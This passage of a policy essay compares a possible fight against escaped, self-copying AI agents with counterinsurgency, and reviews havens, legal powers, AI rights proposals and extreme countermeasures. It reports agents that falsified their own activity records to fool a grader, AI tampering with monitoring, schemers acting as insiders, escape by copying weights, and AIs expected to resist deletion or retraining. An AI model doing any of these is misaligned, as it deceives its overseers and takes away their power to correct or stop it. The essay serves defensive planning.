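The July attack went on for days, although the agents made little effort to hide from people. They did learn to falsify parts of their own activity records, apparently to fool the grader. Wijk and colleagues found small tests of this in about 7 per cent of the records they studied. They found no larger falsifications but could not rule them out.

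In October, Rein (2026) wrote in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that AI systems still seemed relatively bad at hiding misbehaviour from human reviewers. He linked to a case where OpenAI's monitoring flagged an agent within 15 minutes, and the company stopped it two and a half hours later. But he warned that monitoring only helps if an agent cannot tamper with it. Ajeya Cotra, one of the July investigators, told Axios that relying only on more secure test environments was a "losing battle", because agents would be much more capable in six months.

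A company can switch off any of its own computers as soon as it notices a problem. Removing a self-copying AI from computers the company doesn't own would probably take far longer, because defenders may need a warrant or a foreign government's help. The Sality botnet lasted more than twenty years on other people's machines.

### Finding out who is responsible

In RAND's four "Robot Insurgency" exercises, a cyberattack killed 26 people in Los Angeles and disrupted vehicles, power and water. The 50 participants, 17 of them current or former American officials, did not know at first who was behind it. If it was China, they considered it an act of war and wanted to prepare for Chinese moves elsewhere, for example around Taiwan. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help immediately to lock down networks and stop the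 AI spreading, but a government that had just mobilised against China would have trouble getting that help.

Participants looked for measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. Halfway through, they learned that AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading worldwide. Smith and colleagues report that participants wanted to capture and study a version of the AI, but most people with the skills to do this worked for private companies. Participants also knew nothing about the AI's goals, so they could not tell how to communicate with it.

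RAND wrote the scenario with the AI already in systems around the world, which partly explains the participants' pessimism. The July attack was easier to deal with in one important respect, because the agents belonged to an American company that could shut them down and let investigators read their records. If an AI had no known owner, or a hostile state denied owning it, a government would face something closer to RAND's scenario.

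### If the AI is the stronger side

The research on asymmetric conflict assumes that the defender is usually much stronger than the insurgents. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI forecaster, expects this to change. Kokotajlo (2026) said in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* that companies that automate AI research will have swarms of agents hundreds of times larger than the one that attacked Hugging Face. People would then be like the board of directors of a company staffed entirely by AIs, and depend on AI-generated explanations to understand what was happening. He guessed that companies had about a 50 per cent chance of automating AI research by the end of 2028.

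If self-copying AIs turned against humans, humans would be the insurgents. Weak sides have often outlasted strong ones, but mostly for reasons that would not apply here. In Mack's account, the strong side gave up because its citizens grew tired of a war they did not need to win, but an AI would have no voters to answer to. The guerrillas Arreguín-Toft describes depended on their enemy's restraint, which humans could not count on from an AI.

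An AI might also gain power without anything resembling a war. Hobbhahn (2026), in *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate*, describes a scheming AI as a new kind of insider threat, because it appears to help while secretly working against the people who use it. The agents in METR's assessment fit this description better than they fit that of insurgents, since they started inside the companies and often had an employee's permissions.

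Before an AI escapes, its closest human parallels are spies, embezzlers and officers who plot coups. They already have access, so they do not need to hold territory or outlast an army. Organisations protect themselves partly by requiring more than one person for any important step. According to 80,000 Hours, in May 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI required two people to approve access to a model's weights, the files an AI would have to copy to escape. Counterinsurgency becomes a useful comparison once copies have escaped, if people still control most of the chips and electricity the copies need.

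## Which lessons carry over to AI defenders?

Suppose copies of an AI have escaped onto other people's computers, while people still control most of the world's chips. Six lessons from earlier conflicts might guide a lawful defender. Each lesson held because of a mechanism that worked in conflicts among people, so the judgments in this table depend on whether a similar mechanism would exist in a conflict with an AI.

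| Lesson | Why it held in human conflicts | Verdict for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy brings information | Bystanders knew who the enemy was and chose whom to tell | Carries over in part |
| Havens prolong conflicts | Fighters recovered where their enemy could not follow | Carries over |
| Many groups end by settlement | Members got something they valued more than fighting | Carries over in part |
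| Indiscriminate force is costly | It hurt people whose help the defender needed | Carries over |
| Law can be redesigned | Legislatures had time to learn which powers were missing | Carries over in part |
| Suppression is usually enough | Survivors could do only limited damage | Fails if one success would be irreversible |

### Companies and owners in place of villagers

In a counterinsurgency, a villager may know which neighbour hides a rifle, but the bystanders to a rogue AI would mostly hold records, such as a cloud company's logs or a bank's list of payments. Legitimacy matters more at the start, when somebody has to volunteer a warning, than it does once defenders know which records to ask for, because a court can order a company to hand them over. Most victims of the ransomware gang Hive, for example, had not reported the attacks.

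Some companies would have a reason not to report a rogue AI. An AI that paid its bills would be a good customer, and a cloud company that reported it might have to explain how the AI had passed the identity checks. Governments could change this by requiring such reports by law and protecting companies from lawsuits if they report promptly.

The lesson applies well to companies but only weakly to the owners of infected machines. Owners usually don't know about the infection, so treating them well will not produce many tips. Defenders do still need owners to tolerate their operations. The FBI deleted PlugX from thousands of private computers without asking the owners, and a similar operation that wiped people's files could make judges refuse the next warrant.

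### A haven made of data centres

A single country that refused to remove copies could keep a rogue AI going everywhere else. In the illustrative growth model, copies that double every week die out if defenders remove them after five days on average. But suppose that 500 copies run safely in one country, and that each starts a new copy abroad every ten days. This adds 50 copies a day. Abroad, defenders remove a fifth of the copies each day while the rest multiply by about a tenth, so the number there settles at:

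50 ÷ (0.2 − 0.1) = 500

Defenders would face those 500 copies for as long as the haven lasted.

Most proposals for international agreements on computing address a different danger, that of a state or company building an AI that is too powerful. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition of states that would ban large training runs, restrict research that makes AI more capable, and keep advanced chips from states outside the coalition. The export controls would limit a haven's growth but would not affect the chips it already had. A rogue AI might also never need a large training run, because it can run copies of itself on a few chips at a time.

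*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) covers how to locate the world's AI chips, which defenders would need to do in either case. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), extreme shared risks can lead even rivals to cooperate, but states may refuse to limit their own AI if they cannot check that others are doing the same.

Yang (2026), in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, prefers disease control to arms control as a model. The disease model fits a self-copying AI better in one respect. An outbreak endangers the country where it starts, so that country has a reason to ask for help early. But a rogue AI could remove that reason by leaving local victims alone, as most Russian malware does, or by paying the host country for protection.

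Governments have not agreed on either approach. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that the American and Chinese presidents ended their September 2026 summit without a formal AI agreement, although American officials had earlier announced plans for an incident line. Such a line could help each government avoid blaming the other for an AI's attack, but it would not oblige either to switch off a server.

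### Giving AIs something to lose

Insurgents have often stopped fighting because they could gain more through politics than through violence. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) look for a way to give AIs a similar reason not to fight. They consider AIs whose goals conflict with people's and that might defeat humanity but could not be sure of winning.

Under current law, such an AI is its company's property. The company has good reason to delete or retrain it, so the AI already expects to lose everything, and the threat of punishment adds no further deterrent. Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which humans can attack simply by switching the AI off. The payoffs are illustrative, and the humans' payoff is listed first.

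| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 and 1,000 | 5,000 and 0 |
| Humans leave the AI alone | 0 and 5,000 | 3,000 and 3,000 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Both therefore attack and get 1,000, although peace would have given them 3,000 each.

Salib and Goldstein think a right not to be shut down would do little good, because humans would have to give something up to honor it and AIs would expect them to revoke it. They think a contract not to attack would fail too, because there might be no court left to punish the side that broke it. They propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. An AI could then invent a vaccine in return for computing time, a bargain small enough for a court to enforce. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 trades are worth 5,001 to each, slightly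 more than the payoff from a successful attack. AIs with property would also have something to lose, so fines could deter them.

The model ignores discounting, the tendency to value later gains less than earlier ones. Salib and Goldstein write in a footnote that including it would generally just mean that more trades were needed. But this holds only if the discount is tiny. If each trade is worth 0.1 per cent less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only:

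3 ÷ 0.001 = 3,000

Trade would then never be better than a successful attack. A 0.1 per cent chance that relations break down after each trade would have the same effect.

Trade must also remain useful to the AI, and Salib and Goldstein accept that their scheme fails once human work has no value to AIs. They expect this to take a long time, because an AI with more valuable work to do may pay people for jobs it could do faster itself. They also admit that an AI might use its earnings to become so powerful that the risk of war no longer deterred it. To prevent this, the law could forbid AIs to buy weapons or political influence, or to improve themselves without human oversight.

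Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, gives more reasons for doubt. People find it hard to measure an AI's abilities or understand how it works, and a sudden jump in ability could undermine a bargain both sides accepted. AIs could also make deals with one another. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) warns that better cooperation between agents may harm people outside the deal, a problem that a two-player model cannot capture.

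Stronger rights for AIs could make defenders' work harder. *Against Coercion* (2026) proposes giving AIs inalienable ownership of their weights and the computing power they need, which could make it illegal to delete a dangerous AI. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that an AI with rights could still be shut down through due process and by balancing its rights against people's. Some American states are moving in the opposite direction. Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have banned legal personhood for AI, according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood*. Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a bill on AI consciousness 94 to 2 in March 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026).

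Even if the scheme worked, it would be more like the schools and elections that may prevent revolts than like a peace agreement. A government would need to know that no hidden copies remained before it could settle with an escaped AI, so the lesson carries over mainly as a way to prevent conflict.

### Nuclear pulses, internet shutdowns and hunter AIs

Bombing a village can drive its people to join the insurgents. A rogue AI does not need recruits, but indiscriminate force against it would still damage computers and power lines that defenders rely on. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examined three extreme measures that the United States might be able to take quickly and alone, with worldwide effect. In Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026), he said that people "throw out these wild options as viable possibilities" without asking whether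 they would work.

The most destructive option is to explode nuclear weapons in space, so that an electromagnetic pulse burns out electronics on the ground. Each explosion would produce a strong field over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer estimates that covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. A windowless building with metal siding cuts the field to a tenth, and large data centres may have similar protection, but long power lines do not. The pulse could therefore wreck the electricity grid while many of the AI's chips survived. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for a first strike and retaliate.

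An internet shutdown would make it harder for copies of an AI to spread and coordinate, but the internet has no single switch. The American government could try to make the largest networks stop directing traffic, but many of them are based abroad. It has more influence over the domain name system, which turns website names into numerical addresses, because nine of the 12 organisations that run the system's root servers are based in the United States. However, other servers keep copies of the addresses, so most lookups would keep working for about a day, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchange points and the main undersea cables would disrupt most traffic, though satellites and private links would remain. Any of these methods would at best contain the AI, and people would still have to organise its removal without the internet.

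Vermeer thinks specialised AI is more likely to work, although the idea is still speculative. Programs he calls "digital vermin" would spread to the same machines as the rogue AI and use up their computing power, which would harm the owners too. A hunter AI would be more selective, finding and deleting only the rogue's copies. But if people gave it the freedom it needs to beat a rogue, they might not be able to control it. The hunter's main advantage would be that governments could give it whole data centres, while the rogue would have to steal computing power from scattered machines.

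None of these measures is reliable, so Vermeer gives priority to preventing such a crisis and agreeing on local responses in advance. For example, if defenders knew where the AI was running, they could cut the power to a few data centres. The lesson about indiscriminate force carries over, and such force could do far more damage here than in any counterinsurgency.

### New powers and who would check them

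Defenders would need legal authority to cut the power to somebody else's data centre. Four powers would be especially useful:

- ordering a cloud company to freeze a suspicious program within minutes
- cleaning infected machines across a whole country under one warrant
- acting on servers in other countries that have agreed to this in advance
- directing network operators to isolate part of the internet during an emergency

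Checks should be stricter where a mistake would be harder to undo. Freezing a program does little lasting harm, so the law could let an official order it on limited evidence if a judge reviewed the order within a day. Deleting a program should require a judge's approval beforehand, except in an emergency, and owners should get compensation for wrongful damage. Isolating a network could cut off hospitals and banks, so the power to do so should lapse after a few days unless the legislature votes to renew it. El Salvador's monthly renewals of its state of emergency show that a vote is a weak check when the president's party controls the legislature and has replaced the judges.

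An independent board with technical staff could look for patterns of error that no single judge would see. The American board that examined the NSA's phone records was effective partly because it could read secret files. A similar board for defender AIs would need complete logs of their actions, stored where the AIs could not alter them.

Timing is the main weakness of this lesson. American prosecutors could spend years learning to use RICO because the mafia was still there when they were ready. Salib and Goldstein warn that new law is unlikely to appear "in exactly the moment of need". The lesson therefore carries over only if legislatures act before an escape.

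### When one success would be enough

Suppression fails as a policy if surviving AIs could do something irreversible, such as releasing a biological weapon that killed most people. Suppose survivors have a 1 per cent chance of succeeding each year. The chance that they succeed at least once in 50 years is:

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 40 per cent

A government that kept the threat to this level would look successful in almost every year until the disaster.

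Suppression could be safer if the annual risk of disaster kept falling. If it started at 1 per cent and shrank by a tenth each year, the total chance of a disaster would never exceed about 10 per cent, however long the AIs survived. Stricter control of new chips might have this effect, but only if the surviving AIs did not meanwhile become more capable.

Defenders can also guard whatever an attacker would need to make a success irreversible. Laboratories that make DNA to order, for instance, can check orders for dangerous sequences. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards*, Vermeer and Heitzenrater argue that the limits of computation and physics would bind even a superintelligence. Those limits make protection possible in principle, but defenders would still have to find every dangerous route and close it in time.

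States have often learned from an early failure. Japanese police broke up Aum Shinrikyo after the subway attack, and Italy changed its law after the mafia murdered a general. If a rogue AI's first success removed the government or killed most of the population, nobody could use the lesson.

### Two readings of the evidence

On the hopeful reading, lawful defenders will usually win because they have nearly all the chips and money and can ask companies, courts and allied governments for help. The stronger side won about 70 per cent of the asymmetric wars on Arreguín-Toft's list, often against enemies with far more popular support than a rogue AI could expect.

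A sceptic would say that this record covers only human enemies, most of them weaker and slower than an advanced AI might be. No guerrilla army could copy its best commander overnight or become far more intelligent than its pursuers within a year, so a good record against guerrillas is weak evidence about how defenders would fare against an enemy that could do these things.

The hopeful reading is more plausible while escaped AIs are no more capable than the AIs that work for people, because defenders can then greatly outnumber them. It is less plausible if people cannot trust their own AIs. Autocrats who distrusted their conscripts could send only part of the army against rebels, and a government that distrusted its defender AIs might similarly have to leave much of its computing power unused.
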